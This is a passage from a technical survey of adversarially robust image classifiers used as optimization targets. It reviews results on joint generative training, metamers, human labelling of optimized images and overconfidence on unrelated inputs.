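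Stage 2 is much shorter than Stage 1, which took 90 to 100 passes through the ImageNet training data. Stage 2 took 0.78 passes for a ResNet-50, 0.39 for a WRN-50-4 (a much wider version of that network), and 1.09 for a ConvNeXt-L, a more modern design. The whole procedure required 5% to 36% more computation than adversarial training alone. So little extra training could hardly teach a network what animals look like from scratch, so the robust classifiers must already have contained most of the necessary features.

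The generative loss also narrows the gap between the training radius and the search radius. For ConvNeXt-L, searches could move an L2 distance of up to 330 during training and up to 288 when generating the final images. For the ResNet-50, the limits were 60 and 112 in the longer of its two training runs, so training covered only part of the distance allowed during generation.

### When a more accurate classifier is a worse target

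Yin and colleagues generated each image by starting from an unrelated photograph and following the gradient of the chosen class's score in steps of length 8. In the table, robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 radius of 3.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID | IS | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 | 286.2 | 13 |
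| ResNet-50, joint, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 | 322.7 | 14 |
| ResNet-50, joint, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 | 319.3 | 14 |
| WRN-50-4, adversarial training | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 | 260.2 | 12 |
| WRN-50-4, joint, T = 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 | 341.0 | 17 |
| WRN-50-4, joint, T = 65 | 58.78% | 40.74% | 4.94 | 358.0 | 19 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 | 27.3 | 0 |
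| ConvNeXt-L, joint, T = 110 | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 | 310.2 | 36 |

Among the three networks with adversarial training alone, the FID gets worse as accuracy rises, from 15.12 to 37.33 to 44.46. The last figure comes from a ConvNeXt-L used with zero search steps. The appendix explains that a grid search chose the number of steps for each network, so apparently every other number that Yin and colleagues tried for this one gave a worse result. The 44.46 would then be the FID of the unaltered starting photographs. That would also explain the low Inception Score, since photographs of unrelated things don't fit ImageNet's classes.

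This makes 44.46 a useful baseline for the other networks, which started from the same collection of photographs. The ResNet-50 improved the FID by about 29 points, while the WRN-50-4 improved it by only about 7, despite being more accurate and more robust. Both networks came from the same research group and had the same training radius, so the comparison is fairly direct. A more accurate robust classifier is therefore not necessarily a better optimization target.

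The ConvNeXt-L result is weaker evidence. The network's adversarial training used an L∞ radius of 4/255, whereas the other two networks and the search used L2. Its training also used heavier image augmentation, including blends of two photographs. Shorter steps, or steps suited to L∞, might have produced better images than the starting photographs.

The switch to L2 perturbations also explains why ConvNeXt-L's robust accuracy in the table rises from 33.38% to 56.40%. When Yin and colleagues trained another version from the same starting point with L∞ perturbations in both losses, the generative loss added no robustness. Accuracy at the L2 radius of 3 was 33.40%, almost the same as before Stage 2, and accuracy at the L∞ radius of 4/255 fell slightly, from 59.40% to 57.94%.

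That L∞ version had an FID of 4.11, so L∞ training doesn't rule out good generation when the generative loss is present. But its images were grainy, with scattered bright pixels, while the L2 version's were smooth. The two FIDs differed by less than one point, so they barely reflected this difference. Yin and colleagues also picked the Stage 2 checkpoint with the best FID, which is a mild form of the selection that Barratt and Sharma warned about for the Inception Score. As with Santurkar and colleagues' samples, the high Inception Scores are probably due in part to a search that directly raises a classifier's confidence.

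Several models built only to generate images still do better. DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, has an FID of 2.27 but three times as many parameters, and a larger version of VAR has an FID of 1.73 but ten times as many.

The method still worked with far fewer starting photographs, or with none. In tests on slightly smaller images, reducing the number of starting photographs used in training from 300,000 to 1,000 raised the ResNet-50's FID only from 6.64 to 6.94. On CIFAR-10, training and generation also worked from pure random noise, though the FID was 11.98 instead of 7.57. Yin and colleagues note that when the search starts from a photograph, traces of the original background can remain in the generated image.

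### What the better images cost

Longer searches during training improved the images but made the classifier less accurate. For the WRN-50-4, raising T from 30 to 65 improved the FID from 6.23 to 4.94 but reduced ordinary accuracy by nearly six percentage points and robust accuracy by five. The network's ordinary accuracy was then more than 12 points lower than with adversarial training alone. The loss of accuracy was much smaller on CIFAR-10. With T = 40, the FID improved from 28.41 to 9.12, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 92.43% to 91.92% and robust accuracy didn't change.

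Yin and colleagues suggest that the two losses compete for the same features. Heavily altering the training images, by changing their colours or cutting out patches, makes classifiers more robust, but a generator trained on such images learns to reproduce the alterations. Yin and colleagues therefore used heavy alterations for the classification loss and mild ones for the generative loss. On CIFAR-10, adding the generative loss with heavy alterations lowered the FID to 15.35, and switching that loss to mild alterations lowered it to 9.07. Leaving the images for the generative loss unaltered gave a similar FID but lower robust accuracy, which suggests that the generative loss influences the features the classifier uses.

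Changing the weights on the two losses also shifts the balance between generation and classification. On CIFAR-10, weighting generation more heavily gave an FID of 8.77 and an accuracy of 91.16%, while weighting classification more heavily gave an FID of 10.02 and an accuracy of 92.52%.

Joint training also changed the classifier's calibration. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.39% to 1.73% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it rose from 2.66% to 34.74% for the WRN-50-4 with T = 65, in tests on slightly smaller images. This matters when a search stops at a chosen confidence, because 90% confidence from this network is a much less reliable guide to its accuracy than it was before Stage 2.

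Joint training made the WRN-50-4 a much better optimization target but a worse filter. A system that needs both might work better with two networks, with the original robust classifier checking what the jointly trained one produces. Yin and colleagues didn't test such a pair, and the two networks might share errors because one started as a copy of the other.

### Changing the class of a photograph

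For counterfactual explanations, unlike generation, the search has to change the class while leaving the rest of the photograph alone. Yin and colleagues ran PGD from training images towards other classes at a range of search radii. For each target class, they computed the FID between the altered images and real images of that class.

The baseline was RATIO, a 2020 method that combines adversarial training with a penalty for confident predictions on unrelated images. With RATIO, the average confidence in the target class reached 0.89 at a search radius of 8, where the FID was 43.18. The jointly trained classifier reached about the same confidence at a radius of 4, and its images were closer to the target class, with an FID of 25.53. Since RATIO is also robust, robustness alone can't account for the difference.

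In one example, the classifier mistook a CIFAR-10 deer for a bird, giving "bird" a probability of 0.72 and "deer" 0.09. A search within a radius of 1.5 raised "deer" to 0.84. The altered image shows what would have needed to look different for the classifier to get it right. The search uses no other network, so the change comes from the classifier's own scores, whereas part of the result in Zaher and colleagues' method comes from the GAN and the separate robust network.

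A low FID shows that the altered images resemble the target class as a group, but not that each image changed only as necessary. Yin and colleagues offer only example pictures as evidence of the latter.

### Where the data lie, but not how densely

The theoretical optimum of the generative loss is close to what one would want from an optimization target. Yin and colleagues derive this optimum by assuming that PGD always finds the lowest energy, the network can represent any function, and training data are unlimited. At the optimum, σ(−E(x)) is one half for every image that could occur in the data and at most one half for every other image.

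Since σ(0) is one half, the marginal energy is zero on possible real images and zero or higher everywhere else. The exponentials of the class scores therefore add up to 1 on real images, so each score equals log p(y | x), the logarithm of the true probability of the class. A photograph that certainly shows a dog scores 0 for "dog", and one that is equally likely to show a dog or a wolf scores −0.69. No image scores above 0, so even an ideal search could not find a strange pattern that outscores every real photograph of a dog, as it could with a standard classifier.

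The result has gaps even under these assumptions. It allows unreal images to tie with real ones, so a search could still end at an image that belongs to no class. It also gives every possible real image the same marginal energy, however common or rare. If 99% of the photographs of a breed show it standing and 1% show it upside down, both poses get the same energy. The model learns where the data lie but not how common each example is, a limitation Yin and colleagues acknowledge.

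In practice, PGD takes a limited number of steps and doesn't find the lowest energy. Yin and colleagues argue that this helps, because short searches from different photographs end in different places and so give varied images. But the generative loss therefore corrects only the images that PGD reaches during training. A different search method or a much longer search could find high-scoring images that training never penalized. The reported scores don't show whether this happens, since they come from the same kind of search as in training, with the number of steps chosen to work well.

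### Leaving realism to a diffusion model

Kawar and colleagues had taken the opposite approach in 2022. They relied on a diffusion model for realism and used a robust classifier only to steer it. Because the classifier has to judge noisy, partly formed images, they trained it on photographs with varying amounts of noise, to which they added adversarial perturbations within an L2 radius of 0.5.

On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, the FID was 5.91 without steering, 2.97 with a standard classifier and 2.85 with the robust one. The small difference between the two classifiers isn't surprising, because the standard one was also trained on noisy images, which by itself makes gradients more readable. In a survey with 5,018 answers, people preferred the robust classifier's image 40.4% of the time and the standard one's 32.4% of the time. But the robust classifier's images were less varied. Recall,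 which measures how much of the range of real images is covered, fell from 0.59 to 0.56.

### Human alignment between the extremes

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan et al., May 2026) suggests that generative training can also bring a classifier's judgments closer to people's. The researchers trained JEMs without adversarial training and, within each series of models, varied only the weight α on the generative part of the loss. At α = 0 the network learned only to classify, and at α = 1 it learned only which images are likely.

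They compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, and an intermediate α gave the best result on each. The best value was about 0.3 for using the same parts of an image that people find informative, 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks, and 0.8 for matching the spread of labels that people give to ambiguous images.

The network at α = 1 did poorly partly because it never learned to classify, and several benchmarks require a class label. The comparison with pure classification is more informative. Adding some generative training improved agreement with people on all six benchmarks. One reason may be that a classifier can often succeed using only local texture, while a model of whole images also has to account for shape.

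Chang Ortega and colleagues tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They altered each picture by descending the network's marginal energy, then had the network classify the result. This search made networks with α of at least 0.3 classify by shape more often, but had almost no effect at α = 0. The generative part of the training therefore changed the outcome of the search, without any adversarial examples. However, none of the six benchmarks included adversarial attacks, and the researchers caution that a network that classifies images as people do can also make the same mistakes, and need not be safe or robust.

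## What people see in the optimized images

Most researchers who optimized images against robust classifiers judged the results by eye or with scores such as FID. Neither method shows what people would call an image if they didn't know the target class. Someone who expects a dog can see a muzzle in a smudge they couldn't otherwise identify.

Several groups have since asked people to name such images or tell them apart. People often recognized images made by raising a robust network's class score. They did much worse with images made only to match a network's internal activations for a photograph. This suggests a kind of error that tests with adversarial examples don't detect.

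### Naming an image after a brief look

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked 119 people recruited online to sort images into nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds. After a blank screen, nine buttons appeared in random positions, and the person chose the best description with no time limit. A few trials showed only a circle or a triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to work out how often each person pressed buttons at random, and corrected the results for it.

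The altered images came from four ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. One had standard training, and the others were trained adversarially at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. PGD altered photographs within radii of up to 30, a range in which random changes hardly affect what people report. A change of 30 spread evenly over a photograph moves each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, which is visible. But two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so the altered photograph is still far closer to its original than to most others.

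In the first experiment, the search only lowered the score of the original category. With the network trained at radius 3 and a search radius of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Changes made with the standard network had almost no effect. Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse.

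In the second experiment, Gaziv and colleagues used the search to push images towards a chosen category. At a search radius of 30, people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. As a control, the researchers moved photographs the same distance straight towards a real photograph of the target category. This did not change people's answers, so the effect depended on the direction that the robust network supplied.

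The method also worked from other starting points. People chose the target 55% of the time when the search started from assorted internet pictures and 70% when it started from random noise, although for some categories the images made from noise were often unconvincing. Noise contains no original animal to compete with the target, and a person choosing among nine buttons needs only a hint of a shell to pick "turtle". The 70% is therefore evidence that the images contained signs of the target, but not that they could pass for photographs.

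Intermediate robustness again gave the best results. For the network trained at radius 3, more than 10% of answers named the target once the search radius reached about 9. The network trained at radius 10 needed a search radius of about 11. The network trained at radius 1 was much less effective, and the standard network never reached 10%. Srinivas and colleagues had found a similar peak by comparing gradients with a diffusion model's score. The peak here comes from human answers, but its location is only approximate because it is based on three training radii.

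### Shared features or shared weaknesses

One interpretation of these results is that the robust network has learned features that people also use, which is desirable in an optimization target.

The other interpretation is that human judgment is easier to manipulate than researchers had assumed. Changing a photograph of a dog by less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs can make most people stop labeling it a dog. Gaziv and colleagues call such changes "wormholes" between categories and suggest that they may exist near most images.

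Both interpretations can be true, but they have different implications for a learned predicate. If "contains a frog" means that people would see a frog in the image, an image that people call a frog has the property, and the search has succeeded. For many other properties, such as whether a photograph shows what stood in front of the camera, people's first impression doesn't settle the matter. If a search against a robust classifier changes people's judgments along with the classifier's, people checking the results will miss some of the errors. Human review is a better safeguard when the reviewers' mistakes differ from the classifier's.

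People also needed about twice as large a change as a second network of the same kind, trained from a different random start, before their answers changed equally often. The researchers tested the altered images on this second network for a fair comparison, because they couldn't optimize images directly against a human brain. A search that stops as soon as a robust network's output changes to a new label will therefore often stop before a person would agree with that label.

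These experiments used only ResNet-50s and mostly L2 training. Networks trained under L∞ were much less effective at moving people's answers towards a chosen category. Santurkar and colleagues' L∞ classifier, which associated "horse" with blue sky, had also been a worse optimization target than their L2 one.

### When an attack changes the right answer

Robustness benchmarks attack each test image and count the network's answer as correct only if it matches the original label. This is a problem if optimizing against a robust network can change what people see, because the original label may no longer fit the attacked image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

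They first asked how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, whose quality they also varied. For generated images of perfect quality, the formula they fitted to the results is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here L is the loss, which combines errors on ordinary and attacked images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other symbols are constants estimated from the data. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains, which implies an accuracy ceiling of about 90%. Even reaching human-level performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips.

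Bartoldson and colleagues used these fits to choose the network's size and the amount of training data. The network they trained reached 93.68% accuracy on unattacked images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about three percentage points above the previous record for robust accuracy. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images. The people gave the original label to about 64% of them on average, and GPT-4 to 44%. Assuming people would label all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the ceiling is an extrapolation, and the human figure comes from three people who knew the project.

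The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, so a deer, for example, might have become what looked like a bird. The others no longer showed any clear object. Removing the invalid images changes the scores:

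| Who labels the images | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| The network, with people labelling the images it got wrong | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The attack may not be responsible for all 727 invalid images. People's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered ones. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and an image could count as invalid even if no one could recognize it before the attack.

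Even so, some attacked images clearly changed class, and on those the benchmark rewards the wrong behaviour. If an attack turns a cat into something everyone would call a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" loses a point. To score 100%, a classifier would have to ignore visible evidence of a dog. Above some level, a higher score therefore no longer means closer agreement with people.

The same thing can happen in adversarial training, which also keeps the original label for every perturbed image. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks during training create invalid images. Training on them would teach a network to ignore features people rely on. But for someone using the classifier as an optimization target, an attack that produces a visible dog is a sign that the classifier works well.

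Robust accuracy has risen little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. The best of its 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 8/255 reached 75.28%, less than two points above Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and the newest networks there date from 2024. The top-ranked network classified 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best standard classifier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first, but the two networks' robust accuracies are so close that the order hardly matters here.

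If the ceiling is about 90%, the best network, at about 75%, is about 15 points below it. The ceiling may also depend on which network the attack targets, since attacks on robust networks are more likely to add visible features of another class. Invalid images could therefore become more common as networks improve.

### Different images with the same activations

An adversarial example shows that a network treats two nearly identical images differently. The opposite error is excessive invariance, in which a network treats very different images as the same. Attack benchmarks can't detect it, because they only test for changes in the network's answer. Researchers study it with metamers, which are physically different stimuli that an observer perceives as the same. The term comes from the science of colour vision, where a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light.

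To make a metamer for a network, researchers choose a reference photograph x and an internal layer, whose activations are h(x). They then:

1. Start from an image x′ of random noise.
2. Compute the mismatch ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖.
3. Change the pixels of x′ by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, and repeat.
4. Accept the result only if its activations match the photograph's far better than those of two unrelated photographs match each other, and the network assigns both images to the same class.

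In the networks tested, each later stage depends on the image only through the stage before it. Matching the activations at one stage therefore also matches them at every later stage, including the class scores.

Any network that compresses its input has metamers. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to count the directions in which they lie. If a layer's output is a smooth function of d input values and its derivative matrix has rank r, then a tiny change to the input in any of d − r independent directions leaves the output nearly unchanged. A ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 activations in its last internal layer, so it has at least 148,480 such directions at any image. Some of this invariance is useful, since a dog is still a dog in different light, but it becomes a problem when the network ignores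 changes that make the image unrecognizable to a person.

### Recognizing a target and naming it

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared standard and robust ResNet-50s using a closely related procedure, which alters one photograph, x₁, until its activations in the last internal layer match those of another, x₂. Ilyas and colleagues had also used this procedure to build their training set without invisible features.

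With a standard network, the result usually still looked like the starting photograph, x₁, but with a robust network it looked like x₂ regardless of the starting photograph. This also worked when the search started from random noise, and for photographs of objects outside the training classes.

Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move. A small change was enough for a close match with the standard network, but with the robust one they found no close match until the search radius was much larger than the training radius. They concluded that two images may have to look alike for a robust network to represent them similarly. But they judged the likeness themselves, with the target photograph next to the result.

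In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues instead asked people to assign metamers from successive stages of each network to one of 16 categories, without seeing the originals. About 20 people took part in each experiment.

For all ten standard networks in the main tests, people's accuracy fell for metamers from later stages and ended near chance. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the photographs they matched. Training on much larger data sets didn't solve the problem, and neither did training without labels or on images altered to make networks rely less on texture.

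Adversarial training helped the most. It made late-stage metamers significantly more recognizable for every network and training radius tested, though they were still less recognizable than natural photographs. The percentages probably understate this gap, because people who must choose among 16 categories can often guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

Two controls help explain the improvement. In the first, Feather and colleagues trained networks on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones, which didn't have the same benefit. Kaur and colleagues did get readable images after training on random noise, but their noise was far larger than a typical adversarial perturbation. In the second, favoring smooth images during the search made a standard network's metamers more recognizable, though less so than adversarial training did. The benefit therefore comes at least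 partly from the network, not only from removing fine static.

Networks that recognize spoken words had the same problem. Their late-stage metamers sounded like noise, and people could rarely pick out the right word from a list of 793. Adversarial training again helped, but only partly.

The two studies differ more in what they asked viewers to do than in their images. Viewers can more easily see that a distorted picture resembles a particular photograph of a bear than name the bear without help. Feather and colleagues also matched the class scores themselves, which keep less information about the image than the layer Engstrom and colleagues used. Someone who optimizes against a classifier usually has no original photograph for comparison, so the naming test is more informative for that purpose.

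What people see also depends on where the image falls in their field of view. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, showed 12 people images reconstructed from the last internal layers of a robust and a standard network. The participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen while images appeared for 100 milliseconds at various distances from it. In one task, they picked the odd one out of three images. They could nearly always tell the standard network's reconstructions from the originals. The robust network's reconstructions became harder to tell from the originals farther from the centre, until accuracy was near chance.

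Human peripheral vision seems to keep local texture and rough layout but lose their exact arrangement. A robust network may discard similar information. This could explain why an optimized image can look right at a glance but wrong on inspection. For example, a dog's fur and eyes may be jumbled.

### Why resisting attacks doesn't rule out this error

Feather and colleagues explain the gap by comparing sets of images. Given a photograph of a dog, a network resists adversarial examples if it outputs "dog" for every image that people can't tell from the photograph. It avoids excessive invariance if people would say "dog" for every image that produces the same activations as the photograph (the photograph's metamers). These requirements are separate. A network that responds identically to every possible image is perfectly robust around this photograph, but every image is then one of the photograph's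 metamers.

A network's robustness is a poor predictor of whether people can recognize its metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a standard robustness ranking, robustness and recognizability had a correlation of 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Across a mixture of standard and adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.73, but mostly because the two groups differed.

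Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image network, that were about equally robust without adversarial training. The first filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution, while the second began with a fixed block modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. The first network's metamers were much more recognizable than the second's, but only at intermediate stages. The most robust network available is therefore not necessarily the one with the least excessive invariance.

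For a learned predicate, excessive invariance causes false positives that are hard to correct afterwards. Suppose a real photograph of a dog and a patch of noise produce the same activations in a classifier's last internal layer. Both then get the same "dog" score, so no threshold can accept the photograph and reject the noise. Retraining the final layer or adding a second detector that uses the same activations doesn't help, because the inputs are still identical for the two images. To separate them, a check has to use the image itself, an earlier layer of the network, or a different network.

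A metamer search tries to reproduce all of one photograph's activations, whereas ordinary optimization only follows the direction that raises a class score. Gaziv and colleagues found that following this direction often leads to images that people recognize. Metamers show that unrecognizable images with equally good scores also exist. A search that doesn't favor these images may rarely produce one. The risk is greater when the search has another goal that unrecognizable images meet better than recognizable ones.

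### Holding the score while changing the image

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, ran searches with two goals of this kind. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, searches for an image that is as different as possible from a reference image while keeping a chosen unit's activation, such as the score for "cup", close to its value for the reference. The difference can be measured in the pixels, in a middle layer or in a deep layer. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the 4,096 input values of an image generator, and the generator keeps the results somewhat natural-looking even for a standard network.

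Twenty-five people labeled the images, choosing from 12 categories. Some of the images came from a simpler search that only raised the class score. When this search used a ResNet-50 trained for L2 robustness, people labeled the resulting images about as accurately as real photographs. They did much worse when it used a standard network. This is some of the best human evidence that robust networks make good optimization targets, although some of the images' realism came from the generator.

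Adding the second goal reduced the robust network's advantage. People still recognized its images more often than the standard network's, whether the search measured the difference in pixels or in deeper layers. But as the search used deeper layers, the robust network's images became less recognizable and the standard network's became more recognizable, so the gap narrowed.

Maximizing the difference in pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast, while maximizing it in deep layers tended to change the viewpoint or add objects. L2 training deals with small changes to pixels, so it may be less effective at controlling these more abstract changes.

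The searches only loosely preserved the activation. In a test on the robust network with differences measured in pixels, it fell by an average of 34% from its value for the reference image, so some of the loss of recognizability may reflect lower activation rather than invariance. Tausani and colleagues also tested a network trained under L∞. Its images stayed recognizable, or became more so, as the search used deeper layers, but they were judged by other L∞-trained networks, not people. L2 training worked better in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, so neither distance measure is clearly better for every kind of search.

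### Requiring several networks to agree

Many of these errors are specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers, and that the ones they did recognize were largely the ones people could recognize too. Other networks recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of each network's quirks.

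Optimizing an image to match several networks should leave fewer quirks to exploit. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made metamers by matching several networks in turn, switching every ten steps for a total of 40,000 steps. One group of four convolutional networks, none of them adversarially trained, produced recognizable metamers even from layers 80% of the way through the networks. Networks outside the group classified about 42% of these metamers correctly, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

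The method worked less well with transformers, which compare distant parts of the image directly. Metamers from a group of standard transformers looked unnatural and were hard to recognize. Those from a group of adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often misclassified them. A natural appearance is therefore weak evidence that a metamer preserves the content of the photograph it was meant to match.

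Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks rather than people. Feather and colleagues' results make this a reasonable substitute, but networks trained on the same photographs can share mistakes that people don't make. For the same reason, combining several classifiers into one predicate protects only against errors they don't all share.

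## Inputs that adversarial training did not cover

Adversarial training corrects a classifier's errors on images close to its training photographs, under one measure of distance, and rewards any feature that predicts the labels there. Optimization can leave this region by producing images unlike the training data, or by changing a familiar image in a way that people barely notice but that lies far outside the training radius. Even when optimization follows well-trained features, it can produce the wrong thing if the classifier learned a background or a bystander as part of the class.

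### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network almost always becomes certain of some class if the input moves far enough in one direction. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. The proof follows an input x as a factor α scales it up:

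1. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the path αx eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
2. In that region, the score of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed.
3. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the leading class's advantage over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax function turns this growing advantage into a probability that approaches 1.

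For example, suppose two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.2 and equal constants. At α = 10 the gap is 1 and the leading class has a probability of 73%. At α = 100 the gap is 10 and the probability is 99.995%. Adversarial training changes the slopes and constants but not the form of the function, so the theorem also covers adversarially trained ReLU networks.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then clipped the values back to the valid range. A standard CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images.

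One remedy is to add noise images to the training data and train the network to give every class the same probability on them. Another, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), first uses PGD to find the most confident prediction within an L∞ radius of 0.3 of each noise image, then trains on the result. A standard CIFAR-10 network gave noise images an average confidence of 83%, which PGD raised to 100%. Training on plain noise cut the average confidence on noise images to 10%, the minimum with ten classes, but it didn't make the network a safer optimization target, because PGD still raised the confidence to 98.5%. After ACET, PGD raised it to only 11%.

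ACET didn't reduce ordinary accuracy, but it hardly helped on realistic pictures. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 76% both with and without ACET.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, added an extra class for inputs that belong to none of the others. If h_j(x) are the activations in the last internal layer, the extra class has the score

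Σ_j w_j h_j(x)² + b, with every w_j positive

The added class's score grows with the squares of the activations, so it eventually overtakes the ordinary scores, which grow only in proportion to the activations. Rashid and colleagues proved that this prevents the probability of any original class from approaching 1 as the input moves infinitely far away. They also point out that layer normalization, which rescales the internal values for each input, keeps the scores bounded and so stops confidence from getting arbitrarily close to certainty.

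This guarantee is incomplete for an optimization target because it concerns a limit that no real image reaches and restricts probabilities rather than scores. The extra class doesn't directly constrain a search that maximizes the raw "dog" score, the approach used by Kaur and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues.

### Unrelated photographs

Searches for images often start from photographs of unrelated things, so a classifier's confidence on these matters as well as its confidence on noise. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, found that adversarial training alone leaves classifiers overconfident on such photographs. Their method, RATIO, minimizes

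E_in[ max L(x + δ, y) ] + λ E_out[ max U(x′ + δ′) ]

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on labelled images x, with δ inside an L2 radius ε_in. In the second term, x′ is an unrelated image, δ′ stays inside a radius ε_out, and U measures how far the K class probabilities are from equal:

U(x) = −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x)

With ten classes, U has its minimum of 2.30 when all the probabilities are equal, and rises to 4.15 when the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%. PGD searches for a small change to the input that makes the network confident in any class at all, and the training step then pushes the probabilities back towards equality.

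For CIFAR-10, Augustin and colleagues took the unrelated images from 80 Million Tiny Images and set ε_out to 1. They tested the networks on other unrelated images, including house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs and noise. In the table, detection is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 test image gets a higher confidence than a random unrelated image, so guessing would score 50%. For the results under attack, a version of PGD first raises the confidence on each unrelated image within an L2 radius of 1.

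| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 | Detection | Detection under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, ε_in = 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, ε_in = 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% |
| ACET, with unrelated images | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% |
| RATIO, ε_in = 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

Adversarial training at a radius of 0.25 gave the network good robustness on real test images, but it usually assigned higher confidence to an attacked unrelated image than to a real test image. RATIO mostly fixed this at the same training radius and also improved accuracy under attack. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training the network to ignore faint patterns in unrelated images also reduces the influence of those patterns on how it classifies real ones. The ACET result supports this, since the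 network trained with ACET became fairly robust without seeing any attacked CIFAR-10 images in training.

Generative training alone didn't solve the problem. Grathwohl and colleagues had reported that their joint energy-based model doesn't confidently classify nonsense, but Augustin and colleagues couldn't confirm this. They found that the model gave uniform noise more confidence than a real test image about 88% of the time.

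On CIFAR-10, searches using adversarial training at a radius of 0.5 and RATIO at 0.25 both produced recognizable features of the target class, even when they started from unrelated photographs. But the adversarially trained network's confidence rose well before those features appeared, while RATIO's usually rose along with them. The overconfidence therefore seems to affect when a search should stop more than the direction it takes. A search with a fixed number of steps may pass through the overconfident region and still reach a good picture of a deer, but one that stops at 90% confidence may return an almost unchanged photograph of something else.

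On house numbers, RATIO and adversarial training had similar robustness at a training radius of 0.25, but searches against the RATIO network produced digits with fewer distortions.

RATIO was less successful on CIFAR-100, where detection under attack rose from 24.8% to 54.5%, only slightly better than guessing. Some searches still reached high confidence with almost no visible features of the class. In one, a RATIO network classified such a picture as "squirrel" with complete confidence.

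The choice of unrelated images matters too. Most of the CIFAR-100 failures involved the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man", and Augustin and colleagues suspect that the cause was the many pictures of people in 80 Million Tiny Images. RATIO would have trained the network to give every class equal probability on those pictures while also training it to recognize people.

### What the joint generator learned about unfamiliar inputs

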